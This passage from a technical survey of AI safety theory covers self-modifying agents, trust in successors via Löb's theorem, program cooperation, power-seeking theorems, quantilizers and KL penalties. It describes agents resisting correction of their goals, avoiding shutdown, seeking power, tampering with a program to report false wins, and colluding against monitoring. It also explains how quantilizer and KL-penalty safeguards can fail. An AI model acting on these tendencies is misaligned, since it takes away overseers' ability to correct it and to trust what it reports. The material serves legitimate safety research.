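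Limited computation also makes it harder for an imitator to ask for help at the right time. It can detect disagreement between models only by running several of them, but Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run one model most of the time. Running a thousand models for every prediction would take about a thousand times as much computation. Kosoy answered that an efficient predictor could probably still compare several plausible hypotheses, but neither she nor Christiano knew of an algorithm that would reliably include the true hypothesis among them.

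### The perfect predictor and the trained one

A training objective is aligned at optimum if the system that scores best on it would be safe. Whether prediction meets this condition depends on the prior and on what people do with the answers. If a system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A reassuring forecast might also have come true, so accuracy alone does not determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to separate code that people can inspect. They also have to assume, because their theorem does not prove it, that the exact posterior would be accurate enough about the relevant dangers for its guardrail to work.

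Even if the perfect predictor is safe, training has to produce a network close enough to it. Bengio and colleagues assume that the share of questions on which the network is off by more than a small margin falls to zero as training continues. This allows large errors on rare questions, and small errors can matter too. Suppose that, according to the posterior, releasing an answer raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 10,000. A network that gives one in a million whether or not the answer is released is off by less than 0.0001. But the guardrail responds to the change in the odds, which is about a hundredfold increase under the posterior. The network's estimates show no change, so the guardrail would release the answer.

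Proofs about the ideal posterior cannot show how often trained networks make errors like this. Bengio and colleagues propose taking networks with about the same loss and testing whether anything that influences training, such as gradients, predicts which of them behave dangerously. If it does, training might be making dangerous networks much more common than they would be by chance.

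## Self-modification, successors and other agents' programs

An AI system that can write code may also be able to change its own program, so a proof that covers only its current program is of limited use. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will protect their goals from change, because a system is more likely to achieve its goals if its future versions still pursue them. This has been proved for the ideal agent, but it can fail for a bounded agent, and the damage can grow exponentially.

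### A perfect agent that can rewrite itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that, with each action, both does something in the world and chooses the policy that will select its next action. To stay unchanged, the agent chooses its current policy again. In a second version, the agent can replace its utility function instead of its policy.

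Whether this power is dangerous depends on how the agent values the future.

| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to act on later | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one or its future one | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Has no preference, so may damage itself by accident |
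| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

For example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, where a bug lets a certain command change the agent's utility function so that it equals 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command, because from then on every position will count as perfect. The ignorant agent has no reason to type it or avoid it, because it assumes that it will keep playing as it does now. The realistic agent works out that its future self would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present utility function, so it does not type the command.

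Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step its current policy chooses an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on the rewriting.

The proof works one time step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, the new policy has a lower expected utility than the present one. An optimal agent rejects the new policy even if the loss is slight. Any policy it adopts must therefore act optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies.

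The utility function does not need to penalize self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as making itself run faster. But the theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, and a later policy could be terrible in situations it never reaches. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

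Goal preservation also has a drawback. If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to revise its utility function as it learned more, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove any routine that makes it try worse-looking actions in order to explore.

### An agent that is almost perfect

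*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps this model but drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. Its agent is an epsilon-optimiser, whose choices always come within ε of the best achievable expected utility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts them by a factor γ per step, so its total discounted reward from any time onward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

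Without the ability to rewrite itself, such an agent never falls more than ε short. With that ability, the expected loss at step $t$ can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss is the value from step $t$ onwards that the agent gives up by following its policy at step $t$ instead of its original policy.

At the start, the agent multiplies the value of everything from step $t$ onwards by $\gamma^{t-1}$, so a loss of δ at step $t$ counts as a loss of $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice, which includes the choice of its next policy, has to come within ε of the best, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is at most ε. Dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the first term of the formula. The second term is the most the agent could possibly lose.

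Because of discounting, the agent gives the later damage little weight when it chooses. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts as less than 0.01 at the start. The table shows the largest possible loss when ε is 0.01.

| Step | γ = 0.9 (at most 10 to lose) | γ = 0.99 (at most 100 to lose) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.019 |
| 459 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 |

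Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. For example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that one button gives a reward of 1 at each press while another gives nothing. The agent presses the first button 66 times, then rewrites itself to press the second for ever. Measured from the start, this plan loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ in discounted reward, slightly less than 0.01, so an epsilon-optimiser with ε = 0.01 may adopt it. Measured from step 67, it loses 10. The original policy would have ruled this out, because it would again have had to come within 0.01 of the best at step 67, but the rewrite has removed that policy.

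The formula gives an average over everything the agent might observe, so in a rare case the damage can still come immediately. Suppose a warning light has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming on at the first step. The agent could rewrite itself so that, if the light comes on, it never earns anything again. It would lose 9 in that case, but only 0.009 on average, which is within its tolerance.

If the designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, none of this matters much, because by their standard the total loss is at most 0.01. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, they would care a great deal about step 67. They could delay the damage by moving γ closer to 1, but the agent would have to plan further ahead.

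### Errors that do not grow

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. The ability to rewrite itself does not make such an agent worse, because it accepts only successors that are optimal by its own mistaken standard. It therefore passes the mistake on unchanged, and the worst-case loss is the same at every step.

| Error, with ε = 0.01 | Limit on the loss | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
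|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is off by up to ε at each step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 out of 10 | 2 out of 100 |
| Probabilities are off by up to ε | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.7 out of 10 | 99.5 out of 100 |

A loss that does not grow can still be large, as the last entry suggests. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and nobody can repair it. It never breaks in safe mode, but in fast mode it breaks with a probability of 2 per cent per step. An agent that puts the probability at 1 per cent in both modes is off by only one percentage point in each, but it has no reason to prefer safe mode. If it chooses fast mode and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its expected discounted reward is about a third of what it would get in safe mode.

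The wrong discount factor can do just as much harm. An agent with γ = 0.9 would rather get a reward of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards than nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. Designers who discount by 0.99 would value the first option at about 7 and the second at about 93.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The exponential loss is a worst case. The agent in the button example can choose the plan that fails at step 67 because that plan falls within its tolerance, but it has no reason to prefer it. An agent whose errors were random might seldom pick anything so harmful. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying errors that are small on average but occasionally large. They expect many realistic models to show the same exponential growth over long periods, but have not proved this. The worst case matters more if someone else can influence the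 agent's choices, because an adversary could look for the harmful plans that an epsilon-optimiser fails to reject.

The model also lets the agent make any change to itself at any time. An agent with less power over its own program can lose at most the amount the formula gives, and may well lose less. But Tětek and colleagues argue that even a weak influence can add up over a long time, for example if a system gradually influences its operators or its successor's development. An agent that knew it made errors might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but the same tolerance would apply to its reasoning about those errors.

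The assumption that nobody corrects the agent may be the most important one. In the example with γ = 0.9, if people restored the original policy every 20 steps, the upper bound on the expected loss would stay at or below about 0.07. But restoring the policy would not undo any damage to the world, and it would work only if the agent allowed it. Everitt's realistic agent would resist any correction that changed its goals, and an epsilon-optimiser might too.

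### Trusting a successor that one cannot predict

Unlike Everitt's ideal agent, a real agent usually cannot work out what every possible new policy would do, and it has to judge a more capable successor without simulating it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on this problem, calls such reasoning about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, states the principle that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor more abstractly, just as someone who cannot predict a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will beat a beginner.

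Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an abstract design, may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Practical systems use less demanding tests. Some coding agents edit their own code and favour versions that score higher on software engineering benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this score is a poor guide to an agent's potential for further self-improvement.

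Proof would be more reliable than a benchmark, but it has its own difficulty. Suppose an agent, Alice, builds a bridge only if she can prove from her axioms that it is safe. She wants to delegate the work to Bob, who is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. Alice cannot predict which bridges Bob will build and knows only that he will have proved each one safe. To approve Bob, she therefore needs to prove that any bridge that can be proved safe from her axioms really is safe.

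Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, implies that Alice can prove "if my axioms prove this bridge is safe, then it is safe" only for bridges that she can already prove safe without Bob. If her axioms proved this statement for every bridge, they would also prove that every bridge is safe, including the ones that will fall down. Researchers call this limit on Alice's trust in her own reasoning the Löbian obstacle.

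The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if the axioms prove L, then this bridge is safe", and suppose the axioms prove Alice's statement of trust about this bridge.

1. If the axioms prove L, they also prove that they do, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. L and the fact that the axioms prove L together imply that the bridge is safe. So if the axioms prove L, they also prove that the bridge is safe.
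3. By the statement of trust, the bridge is then safe.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if the axioms prove L, the bridge is safe. That is L itself, and the axioms can carry out this reasoning, so they do prove L.
5. By step 2, they therefore prove that the bridge is safe.

Nobody has inspected the bridge. The statement of trust was enough by itself.

The difficulty also arises for agents that do not write formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

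### Partial solutions

Alice could let Bob think but not act. Bob would send her each proof, and she would check it before building. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and she would never have to trust Bob's reasoning in general, but she couldn't start any bridge until she had checked its proof.

She could also give Bob weaker axioms, which her own axioms can prove reliable. Bob would then have to give his successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions that avoid this decline. In these, each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also points out that an agent could avoid some of the difficulty by limiting which parts of its code it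 may rewrite.

Trusting a successor without a reason can lead to what Demski and Garrabrant describe as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. Every version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

A deadline would prevent this, because the last version would have no successor to rely on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, still treats the Löbian obstacle as binding and offers only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof that the successor is safe.

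Another approach replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor, for instance, comes to trust its own later probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties does not want to change them.

Even some ideal agents do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. But an agent that updates on seeing heads sees only a $10 loss and refuses, so before the toss it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay.

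An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that one version of this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. But this version chooses its entire policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later choice.

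A second version chooses one action at a time, as any real agent must. Such an agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too and gets $5, while an agent that planned both choices together would get $10.

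Demski and colleagues prove that this version also tiles if such problems do not arise and each modification changes only one later choice. The agent has to know how it will choose later, but not what it will choose. They also have to assume that the agent can judge the value of that later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and acknowledge that it nearly violates the Vingean principle.

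A bounded agent cannot do this in general. Demski and colleagues hope to build on logical induction, but an inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for deciding what the agent would have committed to. They have conjectures for this case but no theorem. An undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to fill this gap by allowing errors that vanish only on average over time. Tětek and colleagues found that a small margin of error at the start does not limit the damage later, and any result that allows the agent such a margin must also address this problem.

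It is also unclear how much the obstacle from Löb's theorem will matter in practice. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended studying such proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the early results apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

### Programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

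Löb's theorem, which keeps Alice from trusting Bob, can also help two programs cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's code. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, and neither programmer could gain by submitting something else. But if either programmer adds even a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect.

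Critch's FairBot is more flexible. It searches all proofs of up to $k$ characters and cooperates if it finds one that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as its axioms prove nothing false, no opponent can exploit it, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Mutual defection is a natural guess because each copy's search seems to depend on the other's result, which suggests that both searches will run out.

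The reason is that the FairBots' code implies a statement like Alice's: if there is a proof of at most $k$ characters that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate. This is easy to prove from the code, and Löb's theorem turns it into a proof that they do cooperate. The same step was disastrous for Alice because her proofs had no effect on whether a bridge would hold, but the FairBots cooperate when they find the proof, so its conclusion is true.

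Löb's original theorem does not limit the length of the resulting proof, which might be too long for either program to find. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which introduced FairBot, avoided this problem by allowing proofs of any length, so no computer could run its agents. Critch proves a version of the theorem that limits proof length. Roughly, if the axioms prove for every $k$ that a proof of $p(k)$ within $f(k)$ characters would make $p(k)$ true, then they prove $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold.

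If proofs are encoded efficiently, the limit $f(k)$ is large enough as long as it grows faster than the logarithm of $k$. The proof has to include the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ binary digits to write, or 20 for a million. The rest of the argument has a fixed length, so for large $k$ the whole proof fits within the limit.

Critch extends this to programs with different code. They cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and if each searches for longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer. The extra proof length allowed has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the opponent's program. PrudentBot, a variant from the 2014 paper, also cooperates with itself and FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

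FairBot could not do better by defecting once its opponent has decided to cooperate, because the opponent decides by reading FairBot's code. A program written to defect at that point would have different code, and the opponent would find no proof that it cooperates.

So this kind of cooperation is still possible when the length of proofs is limited, but it may not be practical. Critch does not calculate the threshold for $k$, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If the axioms used only ten symbols, there would be $10^{100}$ strings of 100 characters to search. A program could avoid the search if someone supplied the proof. The programs must also be simple enough for someone to prove things about them, which is seldom true of neural networks. And cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people, for example if one system is supposed to report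 the other's mistakes.

### Too little memory to defect at the end

Neyman's theorem shows that limited memory can let players cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, where unbounded players would defect. The players are machines with a limited number of internal states. Each state fixes the machine's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

In a 100-round game with Critch's payoffs, a machine that cooperates until its opponent defects, and then defects forever, needs only two states. Two of these machines cooperate throughout and get 200 each. An opponent could get 201 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, when there is no time left to punish it. But that opponent must count the rounds. Its input is the same every round, so it can count only by moving to a new state each time, which takes 100 states.

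A machine with 99 states can defect in round 99 at the latest. It then gets 3 in that round and 1 in the next, which brings its total for the game to 200, no better than cooperating throughout. So if both players are limited to 99 states, neither gains by leaving the cooperative arrangement.

Neyman's theorem also covers machines with enough states to count the rounds. Even if the number of states is as large as some fixed power of the number of rounds, such as its square or cube, a long enough game has an equilibrium in which both players get almost as much per round as they would from constant cooperation. One way to achieve this is to use up the machines' spare memory. The players begin by exchanging long random sequences of moves, which each must reproduce later to avoid punishment. A machine that remembers its sequence has too few states left to count the rounds. Christos Papadimitriou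 and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that cooperation remains possible as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. With exponentially many states, the machines can remember their sequences and count the rounds at the same time, and the only equilibrium is defection.

This kind of cooperation depends on both players staying within their limits. In the game of 100 rounds, a player who secretly added a hundredth state could defect in the last round and get 201, leaving the other player with 198.

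## Power-seeking and deliberately limited optimisation

Limited memory can help players cooperate, and limited computation might also make an AI system with a harmful goal less dangerous, because it would pursue that goal less effectively. Much of the debate about this concerns power-seeking. Power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may have a reason to gain it and to avoid shutdown. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

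### Counting reward functions

The best-known theorem about power-seeking is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). It concerns optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room and stay forever at one of two places, A or B. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them, and A or B is best in the other four. Any three different rewards give the same count.

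The theorem generalises this. A destination is a state where the agent stays or a loop that it repeats for ever. Suppose that relabelling some states would turn one set of destinations into part of a larger set, and that the two sets share no states with any other destination. Then, of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Shutdown is a single destination, so if the agent has several others, most reward functions give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted rewards, but it requires a closer match between the two sets of options.

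They define a state's power as the reward per step that the agent could earn from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. Place A has a power of 2/3, because the agent can stay there or move to B, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove this.

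### Rules that choose imperfectly

Real agents seldom find an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many rules that are far from optimal have the same tendency. The table shows how likely four rules are to choose the room in the example above. Each row covers two of the six orders.

| Reward for shutdown | Rewards for A and B | Takes the best outcome | Takes the worst outcome | Boltzmann-rational | Satisficer |
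|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 1 | 0 | more than 0.999 | 1 |

The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its reward. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. The first three rules favour the room in four orders and shutdown in two. The satisficer favours the room in two orders and has no preference in the other four.

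These rules have a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. A rule is retargetable from shutdown to the room if, whenever the rewards make it favour shutdown, some reordering of them makes it favour the room. Here, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A or B turns each order that favours shutdown into two that favour the room, and no order is produced twice. If the room had 500 places, at least 500 times as many orders would favour the room as would favour shutdown.

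Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options has this property, such as drawing a few options at random and taking the best. A rule that always presses the same button, whatever the rewards, does not have it.

An agent may also fail to be retargetable because it is not capable enough. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, most possible final screens lie outside the first room. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave that room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere does not affect where it ends up. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, probably is retargetable. So imperfect optimisation can make an agent safer if the agent cannot find the outcomes that give it power, but this protection disappears as its ability to explore improves. If the agent can find those outcomes, choosing imperfectly does not remove its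 tendency to seek power.

### How far the theorems describe trained systems

Developers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking one at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent's goal need not be its reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the count is therefore a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had the opposite preferences only in a very remote sense, because upbringing does not assign values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of ways of rearranging the person's preferences that favour a crime, without making a crime more likely. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a capable system trained on reasonably good data. This is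 a good reason not to treat the count as a probability, but the theorems do not establish whether training reliably produces good values.

He also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the best state in ten out of twelve cases. The theorem would then imply that most reward functions favour Dreamland, and designers could solve the problem by adding states. If a sensible agent would instead value all these states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

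A third objection is that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. In these theorems, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, which might include helping people. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are completely unknown. If one option keeps open everything that another does and more, such an agent never does worse by taking it. But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

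Which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it guarantees a good outcome. The second would give it a good outcome with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second option, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

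This matters less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would then give the agent a reason to try, unless trying required a large sacrifice or the agent's prospects were already good without that power. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where none could hope for that much power. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

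### Unable to optimise further, or designed not to

DQN stays in the first room because it cannot find the way out. Another agent might know the way out but stay because its designers limited how hard it pursues its goal. These limits behave differently, although people often describe both agents as weak optimisers. DQN's limit disappears when it gets a better algorithm or a faster computer, and nothing ensures that its mistakes are safe. A deliberate limit can remain as the agent becomes more capable, and designers can choose one that comes with a guarantee, though they can also remove it.

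MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the best-known design of the second kind, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. Taylor was concerned with utility functions that leave out something people care about. For example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't account for crashes.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which is a trusted way of choosing actions at random, such as an imitation of what people usually do. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total base probability of $q$. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it follows the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that the base might take.

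Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to $q$, so the quantilizer divides each of them by $q$ to make the total 1. The other actions get probability 0, and an action on the borderline gets something in between. Therefore $Q(a) \leq D(a)/q$ for every action. If each action has a cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

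$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Suppose a catastrophe has cost 1 and every other outcome has cost 0, so that the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in ten thousand.

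Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking from a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. If the heap has a million apples, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 that look best, so it gets the rotten one at most once in 10,000 times. A maximiser takes the apple that looks best, which could be the rotten one. The quantilizer's designers do not need to know which actions are dangerous, because the guarantee holds for every possible cost function. Any agent with the same guarantee can take an action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base does, and the quantilizer already takes the best actions that often, so no such agent has a higher expected utility.

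A suitable base distribution can also prevent the tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes that the base gives every option the same probability. Suppose instead that the base shuts down with probability 0.98 and goes to A or B with probability 0.01 each. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ then goes to A or B with a total probability of at most 0.02/0.5, or 4 per cent, whatever the rewards are.

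### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers a single choice. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, each with probability 1/100 under the base distribution, so the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that makes three separate choices with $q = 0.01$ can multiply the risk by 100 at each choice. If it ranks the dangerous action highest every time, it will take all three for certain.

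The designers can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, which brings the limit back to one in ten thousand. But the risk under the base also adds up over time. If the base has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the length of the plan, the limit is 100 per cent and gives no protection.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe one time in a thousand, the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe with $q = 0.01$ is 10 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, but it may be safe only in the situations that people usually face, and an AI system may face others.

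A quantilizer with a safe base distribution can still be of little use, because the inequality that limits its chance of catastrophe also limits its chance of success. If only one base action in a billion would solve a difficult problem, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ solves it at most one time in ten million. The developer would have to lower $q$ to about one in a billion to solve it reliably, and the guarantee would then allow catastrophes to be up to a billion times as likely as under the base distribution, which is too weak a limit to be useful.

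Competing developers have a reason to do this, or to build a maximiser instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that quantilizers and satisficers would significantly reduce an agent's performance, because they restrict all of its planning, and that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify the loss.

### Paying to depart from a default

A gentler limit charges the agent for departing from its default behaviour. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use such a charge to describe agents for which finding the best action takes resources. The agent has a default policy $p_0$, which is what it would do without further thought, and chooses the policy $p$ that maximises

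$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of divergence. Ortega and Braun borrow this trade-off from physics, where a similar quantity is called free energy.

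The divergence is a reasonable measure of effort. If the default is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 actions, an agent that tried actions at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a particular one. Choosing that action for certain has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. (With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

The best policy under this charge is

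$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a driver takes a fast road by default 1 per cent of the time and a slow one otherwise, and the fast road is worth 1 more. If $\lambda$ is 1, the driver takes the fast road 2.7 per cent of the time, and if $\lambda$ is 0.1, 99.6 per cent of the time. As the price falls to zero, the agent becomes a maximiser. If the default gives every action the same probability, the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, extend the model to sequences of decisions.

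Developers of language models use almost the same formula. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to earn a reward, such as a score that reflects human ratings. To keep the model from changing too much, they subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from the original. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each text a probability proportional to the original model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. This is Ortega and Braun's solution, with the original model as the default.

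Ortega and Braun's model and language-model training use the same formula, but for two kinds of limit that people often confuse. In the model, the penalty reflects the resources the agent needs to process information, so it may fall as computing gets cheaper. In language-model training, the developer sets the penalty and can keep it fixed.

The penalty also resembles quantilization. If utility lies between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as under the default. With $\lambda$ at about 0.22, this limit is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. But doubling all the utilities squares the limit, while leaving a quantilizer's unchanged.

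### When the default is only an imitation

The original language model only approximates the people who wrote its training text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the penalty much weaker than it seems. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but an imitator assigns a 0.5 per cent probability to pressing it because it cannot rule that out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the person is infinite.

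Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem can be far worse if the default is an ideal Bayesian imitator with the universal prior, which favours short programs. They consider an agent with a fixed limit on its total divergence from that default.

1. For every program that models the person, there is another that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then maximises reward.
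2. The second program needs only a little extra code to recognise the event and search for the best actions. If this takes $\Delta$ more bits, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
3. The event has never happened, so both programs have predicted the person's behaviour equally well, and no amount of past data can separate them.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives this switch to maximising reward a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$ or more. The agent can make the switch for certain at a total cost of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it goes on maximising reward afterwards.

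The later actions cost almost nothing because, once the agent has begun to maximise reward, the imitator comes to expect more of the same.

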